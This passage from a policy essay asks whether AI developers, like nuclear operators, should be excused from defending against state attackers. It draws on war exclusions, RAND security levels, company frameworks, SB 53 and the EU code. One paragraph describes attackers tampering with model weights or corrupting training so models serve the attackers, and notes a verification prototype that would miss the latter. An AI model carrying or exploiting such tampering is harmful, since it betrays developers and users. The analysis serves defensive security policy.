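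After September 11, insurers generally chose not to argue that the attacks were acts of war. Insurance Journal (2001) reported that Zurich North America would not invoke "act of war" exclusions for any claim from the attacks. IRMI's *Attack on America*, an analysis for the insurance trade, concluded that most of the policies probably obliged insurers to pay. A 1974 ruling supports that view. After Palestinian militants hijacked a Pan Am jet and blew it up in Cairo, a federal appeals court held that the war exclusion did not apply, because war involves governments or groups that at least resemble governments.

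Forty years later the same court held that the September 11 attacks *were* an act of war under a different law, which makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste. A developer wanted the airlines and the owners of the World Trade Center to pay for removing dust from a nearby building. The court excused them, partly because the president and Congress had treated the attacks as war. It stressed that "act of war" can mean different things in different laws.

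A court would probably still treat most terrorism as covered under Price-Anderson. The Act exists to compensate the public, the committee that reported on it in 1957 expected it to cover sabotage that was not an act of war, and the insurers accept the risk. But if a group with a government's support carried out an attack on the scale of September 11, a defendant would have a serious argument that it was an act of war.

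### NotPetya and the Merck case

The phrase is even harder to apply when a government hides its role. In June 2017, malware now called NotPetya spread from a hijacked update to Ukrainian accounting software. It disabled computers in dozens of countries, and staff at Chernobyl had to measure radiation by hand. Merck, an American drug company with no part in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, lost the use of about 40,000 machines and put its losses at $1.4 billion.

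Merck had "all risks" property insurance, but its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. They had good evidence that a government was behind the attack. In February 2018, almost eight months after it, the White House blamed the Russian military, and in 2020 prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers.

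A New Jersey trial judge nevertheless ruled for Merck in December 2021, observing that insurers had known about cyber attacks for years and had not changed the exclusion's wording. On May 1, 2023, with about $700 million still in dispute, the state's appeals court agreed. It held that the exclusion required military action and did not cover every government act motivated by ill will. It considered an attack on a civilian supplier of accounting software too far removed from military action, whether a government or a private hacker was behind it. The remaining insurers settled on undisclosed terms in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

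Another victim, the food company Mondelez, had sued over more than $100 million in losses and settled in 2022. Its insurer belonged to the Zurich group, which had declined to invoke its war exclusions in 2001.

The Merck ruling would help people harmed by a cyber attack on a reactor, but perhaps not enough. The model nuclear policy excludes damage due to "war" and acts incident to it, which is arguably narrower than the "hostile or warlike action" exclusion in Merck's policy. But a court could more easily see an act of war in a deliberate release of radiation than in the disabling of office computers. The ruling also binds only New Jersey's lower courts. It interprets an insurance contract, and courts read doubtful wording in such contracts in the customer's favor, but they need not read a federal statute the same way.

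The NRC decides what operators must defend against mainly by looking at what an attack requires. That approach can't settle a dispute over payment, because payment depends on who attacked, and the same malware could come from a criminal gang or a military unit at war. Someone has to establish who sent it, and in the meantime insurers would have to decide whether to pay for evacuees' hotel rooms, as they did within days at Three Mile Island.

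### Lloyd's and state-backed attacks

Insurers responded to NotPetya by rewriting their policies. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, the marketplace where many insurers sell specialist cover, set new requirements for standalone cyber policies that began or renewed from March 31, 2023. These policies must exclude at least war and state-backed cyber attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. They must also specify whether they cover computers outside the affected country and how the parties will attribute an attack to a state.

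The requirement applies to fewer attacks than people often assume. A foreign intelligence service's theft of one company's files would not normally meet the threshold. NotPetya might have met it in Ukraine, but a company like Merck could still be covered for its computers in other countries, depending on the policy.

Attributing an attack to a state is still the weak point of these exclusions. The market's first model clauses relied mainly on attribution by the government of the country where the computers were. While that government was still deciding whom to blame, the insurer could act on a reasonable inference. If the government took too long or blamed no one, the insurer had to prove with other evidence that a state was responsible. A company's claim could therefore depend on a diplomatic decision to accuse another state. Lloyd's 2022 requirement doesn't apply to nuclear liability policies,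 but it shows how insurers might rewrite their war exclusions after a state-backed attack on a reactor.

Deciding who pays is much simpler when a government acts openly, as in a case the High Court in London decided in June 2025. Western leasing companies had lost aircraft in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and their insurers disputed whether the ordinary policies or the war-risk policies should pay. The court found that a Russian export ban of March 2022 had caused the losses, so the war-risk insurers were responsible. Russia had published the ban, and the owners had bought cover for this kind of loss, whereas people who live near an American reactor have no comparable policy.

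### Who has a reason to limit the damage?

Liability is supposed to compensate victims and to make companies careful. In 1977 a federal judge in North Carolina struck down the Price-Anderson cap, partly because he thought it encouraged irresponsible construction. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies* (1977) found his legal reasoning muddled and noted that the industry denied any loss of quality. The Supreme Court reversed him the next year. It pointed out that a cap doesn't relax the licensing rules, and that a bad accident could ruin the plant's owner anyway.

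Both points are weaker for an enemy attack. The owner would still lose the plant, perhaps without insurance, so it has some reason to protect its own property. But it has less reason to pay for measures that help only the neighbors. Suppose an owner could spend $50 million on a filter that would halve the radiation escaping from a bombed reactor. The filter would not save the reactor, so an owner that does not have to pay for the neighbors' losses would save nothing by installing it, even if it would prevent $10 billion of damage.

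Insurance normally supplies some of the missing pressure on operators to keep their plants safe. Under the model policy, insurers may inspect the plant and suspend cover if the operator leaves a dangerous condition uncorrected. The shared layer also gives every reactor owner a reason to care how safely the others operate, since a disaster at one plant could cost each of them up to $166 million per reactor. Neither the insurers nor the other owners have the same reason to worry about a weakness that only a war would expose.

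Making operators fully liable for war damage would not be a good remedy. The losses could exceed any company's assets, insurers would probably refuse to cover them, and the threat of bankruptcy would not enable an operator to stop an air strike. A government-guaranteed fund would compensate victims more reliably, but by itself it would give the operator no reason to install the filter.

The NRC could still require the filter by regulation, as it requires containment structures, if accidents or terrorism justified the cost. But if the only justification is protection against an enemy's bomb, section 50.13 excuses the applicant from providing the filter, and the war exclusion removes most of the financial reason to install it voluntarily.

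## Could AI developers withstand an attack by a state?

AI developers probably could not withstand a determined attack by one of the most capable governments. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) described five levels of protection for AI models and judged that no one could yet reach the highest, which is meant for such attackers. In October, Anthropic (2026), one of the leading developers, reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had prototyped extreme security measures and was only beginning to implement them. The United States has no design basis threat for AI companies, so each one chooses which attackers to prepare for.

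An enemy would usually attack a reactor to damage it, but a government can gain a great deal from an AI company just by copying its files.

### What a government might want

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids this expense. To use them, the thief needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's structure, which the weights may reveal. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words of text. A developer can refuse to help its own customers make a weapon, but it has no control over a copy running on someone else's computers.

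The size of model weights makes them somewhat harder to steal. The files run to terabytes, so a company can watch for big transfers or limit how fast data leaves its systems.

Research methods are much harder to guard, because an employee can give away a valuable idea in a short conversation. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). A stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but a government that has them can use the method in every model it trains from then on.

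A government might also tamper with a model and leave it in place. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its security plans, mentions attackers who might modify its models after training to sabotage the company's work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals. The company has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This would expose an attacker who swapped in different weights, but not one who corrupted the training, because the corrupted model's outputs would still come from the expected weights.

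Finally, a government might want to destroy the computers to slow a rival's progress or cut off services that the rival's economy or armed forces depend on. Iran attacked commercial data centers in March 2026.

### RAND's classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. Each security level is meant to stop the class with the same number.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
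|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100, with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
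| 5 | 1,000, some with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

The budget rises a hundredfold between the fourth class and the fifth, and a government can do more than even these figures suggest, because it may already have paid for tools and access it can reuse at little extra cost. Attackers in the top two classes can also draw on state resources that criminals rarely have, such as legal cover and the interception of communications. Their attacks therefore resemble those that the NRC wrote typically only a foreign military could carry out.

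The leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred operations of the fourth class a year, but only a handful of the fifth. A developer could therefore face operations of the fourth class routinely, but it could face one of the fifth class only if a government considered its models among the most important targets in the world.

### RAND's security levels

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, applied thoroughly. At Security Level 2 (SL2), for example, a company keeps its weights only on servers, not on laptops. SL3 adds protection against the company's own employees by giving fewer people access to the weights and requiring them to work through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, the company builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software. It also needs four independent layers of security, in case attackers already know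 how to defeat some of them.

SL5 requires eight layers of security. A model's weights must stay on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving users. The company must also put security ahead of keeping its service running, so engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device even to diagnose the failure of a critical system.

A company can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another. RAND listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, including stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins, and an attacker may need only one that works. A developer with excellent software security could still lose its weights to a technician recruited by a foreign government.

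RAND based the levels mainly on expert judgment, including interviews with 32 specialists from government, industry and AI companies. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. RAND also defines the higher levels more cautiously. A system at SL1 can "likely" stop amateurs, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. RAND does not say which level a company should reach.

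### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic has been more specific than most companies about which attackers it does not claim to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) applied a security standard called ASL-3 to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard was meant to protect against criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It also covered state-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not those that specifically target Anthropic with new methods.

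Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a foreign government, willingly or under pressure. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders with no link to a state. Eight days after the change, Anthropic applied the standard to a model for the first time. By comparison, an American nuclear operator must prepare for an insider who helps armed attackers, regardless of who recruited the insider.

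Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, links its security recommendations to what a model can do:

- If a model could help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, developers should take precautions against opportunistic theft. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.
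- If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, developers should probably have security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model.
- If models could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, developers should show that theft would not significantly help anyone cause a catastrophe, including teams "backed by top-tier states". They would again probably need SL4. Anthropic promises research into stronger security and close monitoring of its own systems, but no particular security level.

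Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. Its recommendation for defending against the strongest states therefore already applies, but the company has not committed to following that recommendation unilaterally.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on every developer. If one company paused to improve its protections while others went ahead, the least careful would determine how fast AI advances. This makes some sense for theft, because a government could steal from whichever company had the weakest security. But it applies only while several companies have equally capable models. If one developer is clearly ahead, a thief can't get an equally capable model elsewhere. Anthropic promises that if it is in that position, it will delay its work until it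 can make a strong case that the catastrophic risks are contained.

The recommendation may also be too weak. RAND designed SL4 to stop most standard operations by capable states, not their top-priority ones. If a top-tier state were willing to spend a billion dollars and several years on stealing a model, a developer at SL4 would have little basis for claiming that the theft would fail. Anthropic partly allows for this by asking developers to adjust their security to the strongest plausible attackers.

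### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The public commitments of two other leading developers, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, looked weaker in 2025. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security levels, criticized both in a 2025 proposal for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Google DeepMind planned SL2 protection, which is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Its February 2025 framework recommended SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. OpenAI, according to Nevo, had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

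These criticisms may be out of date because developers revise their frameworks often. Anthropic issued four new versions between its February 2026 rewrite and July. A framework also contains only what a company is willing to promise, so the company's actual defenses may be stronger or weaker.

Outsiders have little evidence about those defenses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that most leading developers might already have the measures needed at the lower levels. But a speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. Any company that allows this does not meet RAND's benchmark for SL2.

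### Thefts and attacks so far

No government has publicly been shown to have stolen a leading developer's weights, but at least one of the most capable models of its time has leaked, and arguably two. RAND cites Meta's language model, which leaked in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. In both cases, someone with authorized access seems to have passed the model on, so the leaks are better evidence about careless sharing than about espionage.

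In the clearest case involving a foreign government's interests, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers. Ding took the files in 2022 and 2023 while working for the company. His case supports the view of the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted that people, more than software, are the greatest danger to research methods.

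In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. The hackers used Claude as customers, and Anthropic did not report any theft of the model's weights. But the case shows that state-sponsored hackers are interested in these models and may find it easier to misuse one through its public service than to steal it.

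The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Copying a file also leaves the original intact, so the owner may not notice the theft for years.

### What SL5 would need

In 2024 RAND concluded that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". It doubted that off-the-shelf products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A year later, Nevo proposed a two-to-three-year national program to develop what was missing. The government would build the tools and facilities for SL5 in advance, so that it or the companies could use them quickly if AI models became important enough to need them.

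Some of this is ordinary engineering that companies could do themselves with enough time and money. Leading developers have as many as billions of lines of code, for example, and someone would have to check or rewrite the parts that matter most. Other parts depend on powers or information that only a government has:

- **Vetting.** Companies can check references, but they can't investigate an employee's foreign contacts as a security agency can. Nevo notes that stricter screening might need exceptions to employment law, and cites the NRC's rules for nuclear workers as a precedent.
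- **Intelligence.** A company needs to know which governments are targeting it and how. Nevo wants the intelligence agencies to gather this information and to give key employees the clearances they need to receive it.
- **Hardware.** Chips and other parts pass through many countries, where someone could tamper with them. The government could trace these supply chains and share protective technology that it has so far kept to itself.
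- **Testing.** Nevo proposes that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every three months, using methods that commercial testers can't copy.
- **Physical defense.** Full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, with the Defense Department or the Energy Department leading construction, and would run them together with companies.

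Nevo suggests starting with small pilot facilities that can run a finished model but not train one. In an emergency, they could also house a model discovered to be dangerous only after training. Moving the model there would protect its weights from then on, but would not undo a theft during training.

Protecting research methods at the same level would disrupt a company even more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe staff with security clearances who work only in approved buildings, face limits on travel and may need to live on site. No one could belong to more than one of the most secret projects. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, so this rule would hinder the work it was meant to protect. The study advises companies that might need such measures to start planning now, because secure buildings and clearances can take years.

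Anthropic's efforts show some of the difficulty. In May 2026 the company was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it expected powerful AI might arrive. By October it was more optimistic. It had tested parts of its work in prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, listed the controls it would need, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. But it had given less attention to the corresponding physical security, and said it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

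### Would SL5 be enough?

Some of the experts RAND consulted thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. At the other extreme, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. RAND did not settle this disagreement, and a public test could not easily settle it, because the governments with the best attack methods keep them secret.

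The skeptics have a strong case. A model is most useful when many people can use it, but every connection that gives them access is also a possible way in for attackers. The attackers can also keep trying for years. If a developer's defenses kept the chance of theft to 10 percent a year, the chance of at least one theft in five years would still be about 41 percent, even if the attackers never improved. Companies' actual defenses may also be weaker than SL5 as written, since companies will be tempted to make exceptions to rules that slow their research.

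But even delaying a theft is valuable, because AI models go out of date quickly. If methods kept improving at the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to match a given model would fall to an eighth in two years. A government that took two years to steal the model might be able to train an equally good one at a fraction of the original cost, if it knew the newer methods. SL5 could therefore preserve much of a developer's lead even if the weights were eventually stolen.

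Delay helps less when the danger comes from what the model can do. A model that can help design a biological weapon remains dangerous even after better models exist. In that case, the value of SL5 would depend on whether people used the extra time to develop other protections, such as better vaccines.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

RAND's security levels are about keeping model weights secret, and its 2024 study expressly left out the problem of keeping a model available. A company could meet every requirement of SL5 and still have its building destroyed by a bomb.

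On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services. The strikes followed a major American and Israeli assault on Iran, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that Amazon confirmed drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power to equipment.

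Amazon divides its computing regions into separate zones so that a failure in one need not affect the others. The strikes put two of the three zones in its Emirates region out of action and disrupted about 60 of its cloud services. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages in banking and payments. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's facilities, and cites the Uptime Institute, which advises data center owners, as calling this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

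The link to AI is less certain. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the American military used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude but did not disclose whether the strikes affected it. Amazon's sites also served banks, shops and delivery companies, so Iran had reasons other than AI to attack them.

The strikes are nevertheless close to what Paul Siegel feared at Turkey Point in 1967. A hostile government used weapons of modest range against a private company's buildings in a nearby country. The AEC had argued that the armed forces should deal with such attacks, but the drones reached two data centers despite the Emirates' modern air defenses. The consequences were very different, because a damaged data center releases no radiation. Most of the harm came from the loss of services, which a company can limit by having computers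 elsewhere take over.

Keeping copies in distant places is harder for an AI developer than for a bank. A developer should spread copies of its weights across several distant sites to survive a strike, but RAND advises keeping as few copies as possible, under central control, to prevent theft. A developer could store an encrypted backup in a vault, but that would save only the model, not the service. To keep serving customers after losing a major site, it needs working copies at other sites, each secure enough to keep out the attacking government's spies.

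## Should AI developers be excused from defending against states?

An AI developer can't shoot down a missile aimed at its data center, and few people would want it to try. The case for excusing developers from stopping a foreign government's spies and hackers is much weaker, because a spy can bribe the same technician that a criminal gang could, and the developer decides what that technician can access.

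The main rules in California and Europe require large developers to plan against theft but don't specify which governments, if any, a developer must be able to keep out.

### What the rules require

California enacted its law on advanced AI, SB 53, in September 2025. Its main security provision applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have begun training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), these companies must publish and follow a safety plan that describes how they secure unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

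"External parties" is broad enough to include a foreign intelligence service, and "internal" parties could include an employee who secretly works for one. But the provision doesn't require any particular level of protection. A company could comply by publishing and following a plan to keep out ordinary criminals, even if a capable government could easily steal the weights.

The company might not even have to report the theft. Developers must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign intelligence service could copy a model and study it without injuring anyone.

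SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", much as section 50.13 excuses nuclear applicants from protecting plants against America's own weapons. The definition has no matching exclusion for foreign governments.

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) explains how developers can comply. Each signatory must write a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors".

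The code therefore names non-state attackers but covers states only through the words "other expected". On a plain reading, a developer that expects foreign spies has to include them, but the developer decides whether to expect them. This is like letting each nuclear operator write its own design basis threat (DBT), much as American operators did before the NRC set a minimum.

The code is stricter about what happens if protection is inadequate. Signatories may develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks, including theft, to be acceptable. They must also report to the EU's AI Office on how their security compares with relevant guidance, and the code gives RAND's study of model weights as an example. But each signatory sets its own criteria for an acceptable risk, so a company could satisfy the code while knowing that a determined government might manage to steal its model.

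Congress has passed no comparable law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that were before it in early December:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block dangerous releases.

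Their comparison mentions no provision that names foreign governments as attackers, excuses developers from resisting them or requires the government to defend a developer. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), doesn't mention any such provision either. It refers to national security but focuses on companies that write their own rules and models that break out of tests. Summaries can omit security clauses, so the bills may cover the subject more than their sponsors and reporters have emphasized.

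Requiring approval before release would do little to prevent theft, because the weights exist from the start of training and a spy can copy them long before the company seeks approval.

### Comparisons with nuclear facilities

Writers on AI policy often mention nuclear power. Political scientist Jason Ross Arnold likens the leading AI companies to "private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs" in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). The policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would sort AI models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities. It would also station independent examiners inside companies, based partly on how the federal government oversees nuclear power plants.

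These comparisons are about how dangerous AI is and how closely the government should watch the companies. Arnold does not take the further step of applying the AEC's reasons for section 50.13 to AI.

### The AEC's reasons, applied to AI

The AEC argued in 1967 that no company could protect a plant against every weapon an enemy had. AI developers face a similar problem, because nobody could yet build the defenses that might stop the most capable governments, according to a 2024 conclusion by RAND. But some attacks are far cheaper. Arnold cites a 2025 report by Gladstone AI describing attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000. The report also described how hackers could work out the structure of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption. If private criminals can afford an attack, a company should not be excused from preventing it just because a government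 might also try it.

The AEC also doubted that a company could predict an enemy's methods, and the court in *Siegel* worried about a company having to prove a plant secure for its whole life. A reactor's walls stay in place for decades. AI developers replace their models much faster and can change their software and staff rules between models, so they don't have to predict threats as far ahead. Data centers are an exception because secure ones take years to build.

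The claim that defense is the military's job holds for missile attacks but not for theft. The armed forces can defend the sky above a data center without entering the building, but to secure a developer's network they would have to decide which employees may copy files, what software may be installed, and when to disconnect a server. The company makes those decisions every day, and a government that took them over would be running much of the company.

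Governments have skills that companies lack. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) mentions vetting people, protecting facilities from intruders and conducting complex counterintelligence investigations. This is a reason for the government to do those parts of the work, whoever the attacker is, but it doesn't excuse the company from the parts that only the company can do.

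The AEC also appealed to a tradition that all citizens share the burdens of defense. For AI, this is mainly an argument about money, and IFP gives a good reason to take it seriously. A company suffers only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its systems. If a foreign government hides a back door in a model for use in a future war, the company loses no profits in peacetime.

Suppose a theft would cost a developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and a $200 million security program would make the theft 10 percentage points less likely. On average, the program would save the developer $100 million, so the developer would lose money by paying for it. But it would save the developer and everyone else a total of $1 billion. The government could get the program built by subsidizing or requiring it, whereas excusing the developer would leave it with no reason to build the program.

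Secrecy was the AEC's reason for not discussing enemy attacks in public. An AI company's weak points also need to stay secret, but a law can impose a duty on the company without making it publish them, as SB 53 does. The law lets a developer remove details from its published plan to protect national security or its own cybersecurity. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Regulators could use a similar arrangement for a duty to defend against states.

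Finally, the AEC pointed out that an enemy might attack other vital industries, which did not have to prove they could survive. Foreign hackers also steal from banks and drug companies, and the law doesn't usually require those businesses to be able to keep out an intelligence service. A developer whose model writes advertisements can fairly ask for the same treatment. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its theft would endanger people with no connection to the company, as a release of radiation would.

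The EU code makes a rough distinction of this kind by exempting a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. This spares developers the expense of guarding a model that a thief would have little reason to steal.

### How AI differs from a reactor

The NRC reads Section 50.13 as mainly covering attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. Stealing a model takes no military force, and an employee's password may be enough. A broad excuse for AI developers is therefore hard to justify, but a company may not be able to stop every thief. The most capable governments have staff and intelligence access that are as far out of a criminal gang's reach as an air force is. A sensible limit on an AI company's duty would depend on the attacker's resources rather than on whether the attack is violent.

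Ordinary precautions are useful even against a state. A government's extra resources mostly give it more ways to reach the same files, and a company can make several of those ways harder at once by keeping fewer copies and restricting who can move them.

A stolen model also cannot be recalled. The NRC could leave airliners out of the DBT partly because operators had plans to cool the reactor after a crash, but a developer has few ways to limit the damage once a foreign government has its weights. Zelikow and colleagues make this point about models that companies publish deliberately, which remain available even if someone later discovers a danger. Radioactive contamination can also last for generations, but it spreads from one damaged plant, while a thief can run a stolen model on as many computers as it can find.

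Protecting a model from theft by a state matters less if the state can get a similar model elsewhere. *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), a CyberScoop article by Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, cites early research suggesting that GLM-5.2 might match the latest American models at cybersecurity. The Chinese company Z.ai lets anyone download GLM-5.2. If the research is right, a government would gain little by stealing one of those American models for its hacking skills. The argument for strict protection is strongest for a model with a dangerous ability that no public model has.

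States are also the attackers that AI developers should most expect. Cuba never raided Turkey Point, but Arnold thinks Chinese intelligence services are very likely targeting American AI companies already. He quotes Christopher Wray, a former FBI director, who said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence investigation "every 12 hours", though those investigations cover far more than AI. A security standard that left out foreign governments would ignore the attackers with the most to gain from a leading model.

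If an attack is likely, someone should prepare for it, but a private company may not be able to stop it alone. Arnold says that asking commercial companies to defend themselves against a determined state is "a recipe for failure". He wants the government to do much more, but doesn't suggest that companies should do less.

The AEC could rely on radar, fighter aircraft and security agencies that already defended the whole country. The armed forces would also respond to an air raid on an American data center, but developers have no comparable public defense against hackers. The FBI investigates espionage, though Arnold complains that it mostly catches spies after they get in. Ji and Lohn report that the federal government has cut resources for CISA, its civilian cyber defense agency.

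The government has become more involved with AI companies in other ways, but none of them makes it responsible for guarding the weights. In June 2026 an executive order created a voluntary process for giving officials access to advanced models before release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that officials can now test models, use them early and work with the companies on security, without owning or running the companies. Officials also temporarily restricted Anthropic's Fable 5.

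Zelikow and colleagues argue that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, already provides enough authority for a security partnership with AI companies. The provision they quote uses the word "may", so it allows the president to act but does not require it.

The lack of a public defense is a reason to build one rather than leave everything to the companies. If the companies had to do whatever the government did not, the government could increase their burden just by neglecting its own part. But until a public defense exists, excusing developers would leave nobody responsible for stopping the theft.

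A developer that can't protect a dangerous model can also postpone training it and sell weaker models in the meantime. A power company could have waited too, or burned coal, so the difference is one of degree. But the *Siegel* court feared that requiring proof of security against foreign enemies would end civilian nuclear power altogether, whereas a rule that applied only to the most dangerous AI models would still let developers build all the others.

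Waiting has two problems. A developer may discover what a model can do only after training it, when the weights already exist, and a company that waits alone may let a less careful competitor go first. The SAFE AI Act would partly solve the second problem. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let a federal agency require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The limits could apply to every leading American developer, but not to developers abroad.

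### Three attackers

The NRC's reasonable-expectation standard depends on what a private defender can stop, not on who attacks. The table shows a plausible division of the work if a regulator applied that standard to a developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon. It covers three attacks and uses RAND's estimates of what criminal groups and state-sponsored hackers can spend.

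| Attack | Who could carry it out? | The developer's part | The government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten criminal hackers spend several months and $1 million trying to steal the weights | Criminal groups and states | Stop them | Investigate and prosecute |
| A state hacking unit with 100 people and $10 million recruits a technician and exploits a secret software flaw | Probably only a state, though a gang could bribe the technician | Make sure that no single employee can copy the weights, and try to detect and delay the hackers | Help vet employees, warn the developer and pursue the hackers |
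| A foreign military fires a missile at the data center | Armed forces, and perhaps militias that a state has armed | Protect staff, keep the weights encrypted and restore service elsewhere | Defend against the missile |

The gang of hackers is an easy case because a company can use controls against stolen passwords and unauthorized copying. It would owe the same protection if the hackers turned out to be working for a foreign government.

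The missile case is almost as easy. A private company has no lawful way to intercept a missile, so the NRC's approach would excuse the developer from trying. A rule like section 50.13 would also excuse it from building a bunker specifically to withstand one. Insurance may not cover the damage, because many policies exclude war. The developer should still plan for what happens to the weights after a strike. If it has to move them in a hurry to a less secure site, the attacking government's hackers may find them easier to steal.

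The hacking unit is much harder to classify, and the NRC's statements support different answers. In 1994 the NRC refused to extend the excuse to truck bombs because such a bombing would not "almost certainly" be the work of an enemy. An operation with a hundred staff, a recruited technician and a secret software flaw would almost certainly be the work of a government, so by that reasoning the regulator might excuse the developer. But in 2007 the NRC described the excuse as mainly about foreign militaries, and this attack needs no soldiers or weapons.

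One way to handle the case is to divide the attack into parts. A criminal could bribe the technician, so the developer should be ready for a disloyal technician no matter who recruited him. Perhaps nobody outside a government knows about the software flaw, so blaming the developer for not fixing it would be unreasonable. But the developer can assume that some flaws exist and arrange its systems so that one flaw isn't enough for an attack to succeed.

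The reasonable-expectation standard has a more serious weakness when applied to this attack. It depends on what a private company can do, and AI companies' defenses are still immature. If a regulator based the standard on current practice, the industry's weak security would justify a weak requirement. The NRC could at least argue that police or soldiers would deal with attackers too strong for a nuclear plant's guards, but no such force would come to stop the download after hackers defeated a developer's security team.

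A regulator could avoid this by asking separately what the company can reasonably do about the attack and whether the remaining risk is low enough to build the model. A company that had done everything reasonable would then not be punished if a government stole from it anyway, but it might still have to wait before training the model.

### Who should do what?

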